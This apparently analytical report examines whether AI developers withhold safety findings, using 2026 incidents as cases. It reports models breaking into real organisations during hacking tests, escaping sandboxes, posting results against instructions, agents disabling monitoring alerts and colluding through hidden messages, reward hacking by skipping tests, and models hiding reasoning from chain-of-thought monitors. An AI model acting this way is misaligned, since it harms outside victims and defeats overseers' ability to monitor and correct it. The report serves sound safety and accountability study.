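A company that discloses early can also influence the rules that everyone will have to follow. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, said he hoped the company's disclosures would inform shared standards and regulations (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). This is a respectable aim, but it could produce standards that suit OpenAI. For example, a standard might require developers to report strange model behaviour promptly but not require them to report failed safety techniques.

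### What the surveys measure

Several surveys measure how much developers share or promise to share. These figures are useful, but no survey measures how much developers withhold.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies. Seven outside experts judged public evidence and company survey responses collected up to June 3, before any of the 2026 break-ins became public. For information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and Meta a D+. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI each received a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral a D−. The three leading companies did better on information sharing than on any other part of the index.

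These grades are weak evidence about withheld findings, because a company could do well on most of the ten indicators behind them while keeping every failed technique secret. Only one indicator is specifically about reporting serious incidents and notifying governments. Others cover whether a company publishes the instructions it gives its models, has signed various voluntary commitments, or answered the institute's own survey.

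Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examines what companies disclose after release. It covers 13 organisations and draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. It finds moderate progress on reporting incidents and policy violations among the leading organisations and limited progress among the rest. It also finds that some companies report security incidents voluntarily but often overlook wider harms to users and society. The public still doesn't know how common serious incidents are.

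The report also warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. This is bad for public accountability, but it matters less to rivals that receive the disclosures.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring what rivals receive. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made commitments, including to share information about dangers with each other and with governments. Wang and colleagues searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that the companies had kept these commitments.

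| Evidence of | Companies |
|---|---|
| Membership of a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Sharing information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Membership of a forum that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 |
| Sharing non-public information with governments | 2 of 16 |

All 16 companies belonged to a government-sponsored consortium, but Wang and colleagues weren't convinced that its members used it to discuss risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic, which had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models, satisfied the government test.

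The study can understate or overstate how much companies share. Companies had promised to share information but not to publish proof of it, and a confidential warning to a rival might leave no public record. A company could also score a point for belonging to a forum without telling the other members anything useful. The figures are almost two years old, and some of the companies don't build frontier models.

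The most direct evidence concerns problems that outsiders report to developers. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. It found "little evidence" that developers publish these reports or share them with competitors, even when competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' models usually has to report it to each company separately, using that company's own form. If the researcher tells only one, the others may remain exposed.

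Longpre and colleagues attribute some of this silence to competition, but they didn't examine companies' internal decisions. A developer may just have nobody assigned to forward the reports. The researchers also looked for evidence in reporting systems and interviews, so they could have missed private calls between security teams. Still, outside reports should be the easiest findings to share, because the developer didn't pay to discover them and the reporter often wants them widely known. If developers rarely pass those on, they seem unlikely to share their own findings more readily.

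### OpenAI's reporting pledge

In its September pledge, OpenAI tried to settle in advance which incidents it will publish. Any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment. Safety and alignment teams then review it and decide how much investigation it needs. Employees who think the company should disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders if their colleagues disagree.

OpenAI says it will favour transparency when it isn't sure that an incident matters, and may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating. But according to Fried and Sabin, security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. Outsiders can't tell when somebody first flagged a case or how many cases the reviewers rejected. The pledge would be easier to check if OpenAI regularly published these dates and counts, or let an outside evaluator inspect the rejected cases.

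The six reports that OpenAI published with the pledge contain details that another developer could use. In one, a model summarizing its own work included instructions to ignore developers' messages, and OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, models in separate training runs used an internal software repository to exchange requests and answers. A rival could search its own records for similar summaries or check whether its training environments share a repository.

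The dates of the incidents also show how hard it is to separate withholding from ignorance. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the reports as covering behaviour observed in the previous six months, but the earliest incident dates from October 2025. Several months of OpenAI's silence were innocent if it didn't notice that incident until the spring, but not if it noticed at once. In Dye's model, this doubt about what a company knew protects it when it stays silent.

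OpenAI has continued to publish since then. On October 20, it reported that agents had weakened or switched off alerts in an internal monitoring system (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

Other information has come from staff. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on November 24. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the sources said some internal models had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

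A rival's engineers could act on a leak like this only if they knew which training methods preceded the deception and which tests exposed it. Anonymous sources may also describe results the companies have already published in some form, so the story doesn't prove that either company withheld a finding.

### What nobody can count

The tens of thousands of incidents that Mills reported in September are the closest thing to a public estimate of the backlog, but they don't measure how much developers withhold. They include both successful and unsuccessful attempts to bypass safeguards, and anything else that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Mills's sources didn't say what proportion was still unpublished, and they thought the total could grow.

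The count also depends on what an investigator is looking for. In July, Anthropic searched 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. Someone searching the same records for every attempt to evade a restriction might find thousands. One report can describe the cause of many incidents, so dividing OpenAI's six reports by tens of thousands of incidents would understate how much the company publishes.

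Outsiders can count only the withheld findings that eventually come out, and these are a biased sample. They are more likely than the rest to involve an outside victim, a large number of staff or a trace on the public internet. Delays also look shorter than they are, because findings with long delays may not have come out yet. If half of all findings came out after one month and half after two years, an observer after one year would see only the first half and conclude that the usual delay was a month.

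Biologists have a method for estimating how many animals they haven't seen, and it could help a little in estimating how many incidents a developer has withheld. Suppose a developer has published 20 incidents and outside researchers independently find 10, of which 4 are among the 20. The developer has published 40% of the incidents the researchers found. If that sample is typical, the 20 published incidents are 40% of a total of about 50, and the developer has not published about 30.

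The sample probably isn't typical. Outsiders find incidents that leave public traces, and a developer that expects exposure is more likely to publish those, so the true number would be higher than 50. The method also can't distinguish an incident the developer is hiding from one it hasn't noticed. It gives no estimate for failed safety techniques, because outside researchers have no way to find a sample of them.

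## The 2026 break-ins by models under test, and who knew what when

In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The companies have published many of the dates, so outsiders can partly reconstruct who knew what and when. If secrecy led any of these developers to repeat a rival's trial, the dates should show that one company was keeping quiet about the hazard when another encountered it.

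Irregular's tests led to break-ins by all four developers' models. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* describes Irregular as a Tel Aviv security-testing company, formerly called Pattern Labs, with a reported valuation of $450 million. Developers hire it to find out how well a new model can hack. In a typical test, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a secret piece of text, the "flag", from a computer on a simulated network. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but the test computers had a live connection.

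OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was a separate event, which began in OpenAI's own test environment.

### The dates

The table lists the incidents roughly in the order they happened. The last column gives the date of the developer's first public account of each one.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When rivals could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | September |
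| Three other Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April | July 24 | July 30 |
| An OpenAI research model gets onto the internet and posts test results | By about May 11 | Before July 20 | July 20 |
| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies | May | Late July | September 18 |
| An OpenAI model breaks into a website in an Irregular test | Probably May | July 29 | August 4 |
| A Meta model breaks into a company in an Irregular test | Probably May | Late July | By August 7 |
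| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | July 9–13 | July 20 | July 21 |
| Models from OpenAI and another developer exceed their limits in a UK AI Security Institute test | July 25–28 | August 3 (OpenAI) | August 4 |
| An OpenAI agent gets past an internet filter during training | September 20 | By September 25 | By September 25 |

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) places the Irregular incidents in May. That may be right for OpenAI's and Meta's, but Anthropic's began earlier.

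Rivals could also hear of an incident before the public did. On August 4, OpenAI (2026) wrote that Irregular had told the company about its own incident on July 29 and had also communicated about related incidents at other developers.

### Anthropic's search of its records

OpenAI's disclosure on Tuesday, July 21, prompted Anthropic to search its own records, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began the search that Thursday, saw signs the same day that Claude may have reached the internet, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By Friday it had identified three incidents. On Monday, July 27, it notified Irregular and the affected organisations, though it was still trying to reach one of them when it published its report on July 30.

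The search covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, contained a break-in. Someone who read a random 1% of the runs would have had a 6% chance of finding any of the six.

The three incidents involved different models, which behaved differently:

- **Claude Opus 4.7:** The fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, the model attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised each time that the system was real, and carried on.
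- **Claude Mythos 5:** The model published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company.
- **An internal research model:** The model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the computer had nothing to do with the exercise.

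The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins, so having outside victims did not bring these incidents to light.

Anthropic's first search also missed the January incident, because the AI agents it used to find the relevant records overlooked another set of tests with internet access. Anthropic's staff came across this set in August, while gathering material for METR to review, and found the incident in it.

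The company then searched about 481 million records, including training runs and tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million records (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reports that this search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

That is fairly reassuring, although a model did the final reading. A new type of monitor that reads a model's chain of thought missed the Mythos 5 incident when Anthropic tested it, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. The large search did catch that incident, but Anthropic already knew about it.

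### One disclosure and its consequences

The spring break-ins don't meet the first of the five conditions for blaming secrecy, that the first developer knows of the hazard. As far as the published accounts show, no developer knew about the break-ins before late July. Anthropic says that Irregular didn't know about the open internet connection either. Checking the connection before the tests began might have prevented some of the break-ins.

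Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, which have an interest in saying they hadn't noticed. METR may be able to check Anthropic's account. Under an extendable eight-week agreement, METR can read records from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who have permission to share confidential information.

The events after July 21 support disclosure more strongly than those of the spring count against secrecy. After OpenAI (2026) published its statement, Anthropic searched its records and alerted Irregular within six days. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had also broken into a real website. OpenAI therefore learned of a second incident within eight days of disclosing the first.

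Publicity about the attack alone does not seem to have been enough to prompt Anthropic's search. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and Anthropic started searching a week later, after OpenAI said its own models were responsible. A rival may pay more attention when it learns that the danger came from a test much like its own. A private call from OpenAI to Anthropic might have worked just as well, though it would not have reached developers that OpenAI didn't think to call.

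Had OpenAI stayed silent, the fault at Irregular could have lasted longer. Suppose developers had put another 20,000 runs through the faulty environment, with break-ins at the rate Anthropic found. There would have been a 57% chance of at least one more. (The rate is only a rough guide, but it is consistent with Irregular's own figure of fewer than one incident in 10,000 advanced simulations.)

OpenAI deserves limited credit for volunteering the information, because the victim had already gone public. In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, the blogger thezvi argues that companies earn no credit for forced disclosures, but that outsiders should still be careful not to punish them for disclosing. OpenAI's disclosure had a useful effect on Anthropic, whatever the reasons for it.

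### What OpenAI knew before July 20

The best counterexample is an incident that OpenAI disclosed one day before its statement on Hugging Face. An unreleased research model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, got onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that this happened at least ten weeks before the disclosure, so by about May 11. In the meantime, OpenAI publicised the model's success in mathematics without mentioning its misbehaviour.

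This case meets the first condition, because OpenAI recorded the model's misbehaviour and withdrew the model until researchers could control it better. It probably meets the second as well, because a rival who saw the results on a public website would have been unlikely to guess that a model had posted them against instructions.

Whether the case meets the third condition, a common hazard, depends on how the hazard is described. OpenAI's model got around restrictions on its internet access, while the models at Irregular found an open connection. Reporters also had trouble distinguishing the two. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction that, according to Anthropic, its models did not "escape". But in July Anthropic searched for any sign that Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. A report of the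 GitHub incident would have been a good reason to run the same search.

It is less clear that rivals would have acted on such a report. The GitHub incident embarrassed OpenAI but apparently harmed nobody else, whereas the Hugging Face incident was an attack on a company that many AI developers use. Anthropic cites only the Hugging Face incident as the reason for its search. The two disclosures came a day apart, so nobody can tell whether the GitHub incident alone would have prompted one.

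Suppose it would have been. If OpenAI had met the twelve-business-day limit it later set for cases needing a minor investigation, it would have published by about May 27. If Anthropic had then taken six days to search its records and alert Irregular, as it did in July, Irregular would have known by early June, about eight weeks sooner than it did.

That would have been too late to prevent Gemini's break-ins in May or Anthropic's earliest ones. It could have prevented any that happened in June or July, and the companies the models had already broken into could have changed their passwords about two months earlier. If OpenAI had published on the day of the incident, Irregular might have known by May 17, and a few of the May break-ins might not have happened. Earlier publication would probably have reduced the harm, but secrecy was not the main cause.

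According to the commentator thezvi, people had also repeatedly warned OpenAI that such incidents were coming, and its models had been leaving their sandboxes regularly. This summary is weaker evidence than a dated record, but it is consistent with OpenAI's admission that in late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet.

The more OpenAI learned from these warnings, the less a rival's silence is to blame for the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI already had evidence that its own models could get onto the internet, and some of its staff had encountered the problem, before it left a more capable model to work on hacking tasks with reduced safeguards. Publication in May might still have helped, because outsiders would have asked what OpenAI was doing about its other sandboxes.

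### How the first explanations held up

A disclosure can prompt a rival to search its own records even if its explanation of the incident is wrong. The explanation matters more when the rival decides what to fix, and several of the first explanations in 2026 were incomplete.

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It said Claude had attacked real systems because the model believed they were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now faulted the models for "biased reasoning", meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified what they were doing, and for pursuing the task recklessly.

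Experiments led to this change of view. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the original run and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but its behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw individual pieces of the evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

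Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. It is hard to know how they would behave in a real case, because these runs were simulations and the newer models identified them as such before acting. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed the problem. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

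The July report gave rivals good reason to check whether their test computers were connected to the internet, and the September report gave them reason to check how their models behave on connected computers as well. Anthropic says its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly. Disclosing early seems to have been a good choice, because the simpler warning was enough to act on, but it worked only because Anthropic published again.

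Outside reviewers also changed the account of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assessed the models' behaviour. Hugging Face's engineers had reconstructed about 17,600 actions and concluded, in a report quoted by thezvi, that the attack was an attempt to steal the answers to a test.

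METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on August 26, gave a different motive. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand the program that scored them. METR also found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. This gave developers a reason to look for communication between agents, whereas a developer that had read only the first account might just have moved its answer keys somewhere safer.

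Irregular, the supplier, gave the least informative explanation. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, traces the problem to one test of whether a model could help a dishonest employee steal a company's data. Irregular's engineers had given the invented company a name that matched a little-known real website. Most runs stayed inside the simulation. The others were hard to spot because they usually went wrong after hundreds of steps, and because a hacking test is full of suspicious activity even when it goes as planned.

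Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, later blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg. He called the repair "very straightforward" and said Irregular had made it the same day. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours for its tests. If haste contributed to the fault, that supports the view that competition can cause repeated hazards directly, through the pressure to finish testing before a release.

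The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports criticism of Irregular's post by Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey. He pointed out that incidents with a shared cause are still separate. Irregular had given three explanations for the matching name: its staff had made a mistake, the website was too obscure to find, and new websites can appear after a test is designed. Each calls for a different remedy, and Irregular did not say in the post which applied.

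Woodward's first criticism seems right. Anthropic says its three incidents came from three different scenarios and only one involved a matching name, so checking the names of invented companies would not have prevented the other two. Irregular acknowledges that internet access caused most of the problems, which is the more useful lesson for a rival, but it says little in its post about how the connection came to be open.

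### Google's seven weeks of silence

Google is the clearest case of a developer knowing about its model's break-ins and not telling the public. It confirmed them on September 18, only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. In one run, Gemini guessed a password to get into a real company's service. In two others, it found login details in public code repositories and used them to enter two more companies' systems.

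The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google did not think the incidents required public disclosure. According to ANI, Google reasoned that the model had done no damage and had disconnected when it detected the error. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company rewards outsiders for finding flaws in its systems. Critics replied that breaking into outside companies' networks was a serious failure of containment.

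The comparison with a bug bounty is weak, because a company that offers one has invited people to look for flaws, and Gemini's targets had not. But Google says it informed the three companies and the federal authorities, who needed to know about the incidents.

Rivals probably lost little from Google's silence. Irregular says it had notified "all relevant labs" by the end of July and had fixed the fault. Anthropic described the open connection publicly on July 30, and OpenAI described its own case on August 4. By the time Google could have published a careful report, developers had two others to read, and nobody could repeat that trial at Irregular. The silence therefore seems to fail the second condition, since rivals could learn of the hazard elsewhere, and probably the fourth, since one more report of the same fault was unlikely to change what they did.

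Other developers did lose some evidence about how models behave. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said that Gemini stopped in all three cases and had "acted appropriately". If Gemini stops reliably, other developers would want to know how Google trained it. But three cases are weak evidence that it does, because a model that stops 70% of the time would stop in all three about a third of the time.

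Anthropic's research model also stopped when it recognised a real target. But when Anthropic restarted the run from earlier points, the model continued the attack in most cases, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. A similar experiment on Gemini would show whether Google's model was more dependable. Google has not said which version of Gemini was involved, which makes it harder for outsiders to test the claim.

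Irregular also kept quiet about Google. After the first three developers made their announcements, it declined to say whether there had been other incidents. In its August post, it said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google had not yet made any. A supplier may have to protect a client's confidentiality, but readers of the post would reasonably have concluded that only three developers were affected.

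The word "relevant" also makes Irregular's assurance that it told everyone ambiguous. It could mean every customer whose model broke into something, or every customer whose tests used the faulty environment. The second group would want to know too, since their models might have reached the internet unnoticed. A commentary in SC Media proposes that contracts require a testing company to warn every customer whose tests used a faulty environment, even if the fault was found in someone else's test.

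For this to work, the testing company would have to record the environment version and internet access for each run, so that it could search those records when it found a fault. Customers would learn whether the fault affected them without seeing anything about a competitor's model. Such a rule would have made little difference to the four developers in July, if Irregular did notify them all. It would help most with a fault that had not yet led to a break-in.

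### The same hazard after the warnings

Two incidents happened after OpenAI's July 21 disclosure, showing how much of the hazard can remain once it is no longer secret.

On July 25, the UK AI Security Institute began a test of models from OpenAI and another developer. It gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the safeguards that block hacking. OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 events in which a model went beyond its limits, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had told the models which networks they could attack, but not how they could use the internet. The other developer was probably Anthropic, which mentions a separate incident that the institute reported in testing Mythos 5.

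The institute chose to accept a hazard that was already public, so secrecy does not explain its decision. It had a reason, since a test without internet access may underestimate what a model can do for a real attacker. Both the institute and Lahav have argued that some tests need controlled access to realistic online environments.

The institute also noticed the problem much sooner, so the same hazard did less damage this time. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour, whereas Anthropic's April break-ins had gone unnoticed for about three months. A spokesperson for the institute told The Record that its investigation had found no harm.

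Anthropic had identified its three incidents by July 24, the day before the institute's test began. It therefore knew that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems when it had internet access, which was more specific than anything OpenAI had published. Anthropic reports that it notified Irregular, the affected organisations and the team that runs the software registry, but does not mention the institute. Anthropic may have warned the institute privately, or may not have known that a test was about to start.

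If Anthropic gave no warning, this is the closest example among the 2026 break-ins of a finding that could have changed someone else's trial but arrived too late. The delay was only a few days, including a weekend, and an evaluator ran the trial, not a rival developer. Even with a warning, the institute might have gone ahead, perhaps with clearer instructions about the internet. The episode still suggests that a developer should warn everyone testing the same model without waiting to finish its public report.

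OpenAI's September incident is simpler because the company did not need a rival to warn it of the danger. It had already spent two months investigating and publicly discussing how its models reached the internet. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reports that on September 20 an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools.

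## Training accidents that happened at more than one developer

OpenAI and Anthropic have both let graders see what their models wrote while reasoning, a hazard OpenAI had publicly warned other developers about. This meant that training could reward or penalise the reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its intentions. Most of these cases seem to have been caused by technical mistakes.

During reinforcement learning, a model gains nothing by disguising its reasoning if the grader sees only the finished work. If the grader also reads the reasoning and marks down any plan to cheat, the model can avoid the penalty by working honestly or by cheating without writing down the plan.

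Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 20% of the time and a cheat succeeds 90% of the time. The grader gives 1 point for success but nothing if it reads a plan to cheat. Honest work then earns 0.2 points on average, cheating with a stated plan earns 0, and cheating without one earns 0.9. If the model ever cheats by chance without stating a plan, training will favour that behaviour over honest work.

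### OpenAI's public warning

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues first show why developers want to read a model's reasoning. While OpenAI was training a frontier model on programming tasks, the model found two tricks that worked on nearly all of them. It could end the program before all the tests ran, or make the tests skip themselves. GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, caught 95% of these attempts when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions, but 60% when it saw only the actions and outputs.

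The researchers then trained a less advanced model to repair code that was failing its tests. They told the model not to edit the tests but left it able to do so. They counted an attempt as cheating if the code passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. In this experiment, the monitor read only the model's reasoning.

With ordinary training, the model cheated more and more often, but it wrote about its plans so openly that the monitor caught nearly every case. The researchers then changed the reward so that the model had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. After this change, the model cheated less and solved more tasks honestly, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it.

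A developer could easily mistake this for success, because the model's work improves while the number of alarms falls towards zero. Baker and colleagues knew the model was still cheating only because they had designed tasks where they could check for it independently. Most real training tasks don't allow such a check.

The experiment has limits. The cheating was simple, and a monitor that could see the model's actions would probably have caught more of it. A model may also need to write out its plans to cheat in more complicated ways. OpenAI still thought the result was serious enough to warn its competitors. In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 10, 2025), it strongly recommended that developers of such models avoid applying strong supervision directly to the reasoning, and it advised extreme caution even with light supervision. Developers that wanted to show users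 a presentable version could have a separate model summarise the reasoning.

### Anthropic's three incidents

Anthropic has since disclosed three incidents, collected in Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought). The earliest involved Claude Opus 4, and Redwood attributes it to unclear priorities about whether to keep the reasoning away from graders, rather than to a technical fault. Anthropic released that model in May 2025, so some of its training may have preceded OpenAI's warning.

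The other two incidents were technical errors. One exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. The other affected Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, including about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes, according to Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on that model. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems.

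Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. In one evaluation, the model had to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long written reasoning, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. The error could have contributed to the increase, but so could the model's greater general ability. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would need to compare Mythos Preview with a version trained without the error.

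Anthropic's description of the error covers the affected models and tasks but not how the company found it. Some nearby content is redacted to protect intellectual property. Redwood guesses that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking that every task hid the reasoning. It thinks a few hours of work should have been enough to notice the problem in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, and a couple of person-weeks should have been enough to set up a fairly reliable check.

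Redwood also notes that Anthropic's safety case for Mythos Preview didn't depend much on reading the model's reasoning, so preventing these accidents was not a top priority for the company. Redwood doesn't consider them typical of Anthropic's safety work. But Anthropic repeated the mistake after noticing it in its own systems, and no disclosure by a rival could have prevented that.

### OpenAI finds the same fault

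In May 2026, OpenAI reported that it had made the same mistake. Redwood had earlier applauded the company for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning out of training. According to SDP Noticias' *OpenAI detecta error en GPT-5 y descarta riesgos de seguridad inmediatos*, the affected models were GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini, and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4.

Three kinds of grading had gone wrong:

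- **Usefulness:** Graders that rewarded useful work could read the reasoning in under 0.6% of samples for GPT-5.4 Thinking and under 1.5% for GPT-5.4 mini.
- **Unnecessary questions:** Graders that penalised needless requests for confirmation could read the reasoning of the Instant models and GPT-5.3 mini.
- **Planted instructions:** Graders that penalised a model for obeying instructions hidden in outside material could read the reasoning in under 0.3% of samples. This affected GPT-5.3 mini and the Instant models from GPT-5.2 onwards.

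Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* puts the share for GPT-5.4 Thinking at 1.5%, more than twice the figure in SDP Noticias. Both figures are well below Anthropic's 8%.

OpenAI found the errors by running a new system on records of past training. The system searches the material sent to graders for text from a model's reasoning, and OpenAI later expanded it to catch future errors. Redwood doesn't say whether Anthropic's disclosure prompted the search. OpenAI reported its errors about a month after Anthropic's risk report, but it may have started working on the system before that report.

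Large errors are much easier for a person to find than small ones. Redwood suggests checking 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. The table shows the chance that this check would find each error, assuming the person always recognised the problem. The three smaller shares are upper limits, so the chances of finding those errors could be lower.

| Share of samples affected | Chance of finding one in 100 | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
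|---|---|---|
| 8% (Claude Mythos Preview) | Over 99.9% | 36 |
| 1.5% (OpenAI's highest reported share) | 78% | About 200 |
| 0.3% (OpenAI's planted-instruction graders) | 26% | About 1,000 |
| 0.01% (the smaller error in Claude Opus 4.6) | 1% | About 30,000 |

A person could have found Anthropic's large error in an afternoon, but finding the smaller ones requires software. Redwood also suggests changing only the reasoning in a random sample of attempts and checking whether the score changes. This could reveal an influence that a text search would miss, for example if a program paraphrased the reasoning before passing it to the grader.

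### Did the accidents do any damage?

OpenAI tested in several ways whether the errors had made its models harder to monitor. It compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that couldn't, and found no measurable effect on the scores. A general measure of how well monitors could read the models stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, and this measure didn't change, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

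In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately graded models' reasoning to see how much grading it would take to change that reasoning. In all but one experiment, it graded more samples than the accidents had affected in any released model. None of the experiments changed the features of the reasoning that OpenAI measured, such as how confident it sounded.

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. It said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models. Its remaining doubt was about rare kinds of reasoning that an average score would miss.

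Suppose a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers its score only in those cases. If the errors affected 1.5% of all attempts, the penalty would apply to 15 attempts in every million. (Redwood's review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic mistake.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the desire without losing it, while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. Redwood estimated perhaps a 3% chance that training had suppressed something like this.

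Even then, monitors would probably still catch the model planning a specific harmful act. They would mainly lose evidence that the model had a bad goal. Later models could also learn to leave that evidence out, because developers train new models partly on the output of old ones.

Redwood's view also depends on trusting OpenAI. Redwood said the evidence would be "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who assumed OpenAI had selected it to reassure people. OpenAI did add answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing.

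### What the warning left out

Secrecy about the basic hazard can't explain these accidents, because OpenAI had published the experiment and the resulting recommendation. OpenAI's own accidents are the clearest evidence, since it had access to its own findings. The second of the five conditions for blaming secrecy is therefore not met, and the fifth is doubtful because neither company has linked the accidents to any actual harm.

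In March 2025, OpenAI told developers what not to do, but they also needed to know how to make sure that a large training system followed the recommendation. OpenAI didn't warn them that one team's grader might read the reasoning by accident, or explain how to search for such a fault. It may not have known this itself, in which case it wasn't withholding a finding.

Anthropic reported the smaller technical error in its system card for Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. That could have prompted a careful reader at OpenAI to check OpenAI's own graders. But GPT-5.1 Instant, the earliest of OpenAI's affected models, had come out the previous November, and GPT-5.4 followed only about a month after the card. The warning came too late for some of these models, and possibly for all of them.

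A developer could publish the rules its software uses to find reasoning in a grader's input without revealing what it trains its models to do. Other companies would have to adapt the rules to the way they store their data, but they could start from a method that had already found real errors. They could also test the software by planting a few faults.

Redwood says the most important omission from OpenAI's report is the scale of its reinforcement learning, which the company left out because the information is commercially sensitive. Rivals could have used this information, and its omission is unusually direct evidence of a developer withholding part of a safety finding to protect its business.

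A rival can learn little from percentages alone about how much training took place on the exposed reasoning. If OpenAI trained a model on 10 million samples, 0.6% would be 60,000, but if it used a billion, 0.6% would be 6 million. A rival that discovered it had accidentally graded the reasoning in a million samples couldn't tell whether OpenAI's reassuring results covered a case that large or only much smaller ones.

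Redwood estimated that the full training run might have involved ten trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). If the grader was active for 1.5% of them and responded to the reasoning 1% of that time, its response to the reasoning would have affected 1.5 billion tokens. Even such a small percentage could be more training than almost any published study of the hazard had used.

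OpenAI could have shared the number of affected samples privately, or published a broad range. If it had published a range of one to ten million, for example, a rival with a million affected samples would have known that its own accident was no larger than OpenAI's. The range would also have revealed something about OpenAI's training, especially alongside the published percentages, but less than an exact figure would.

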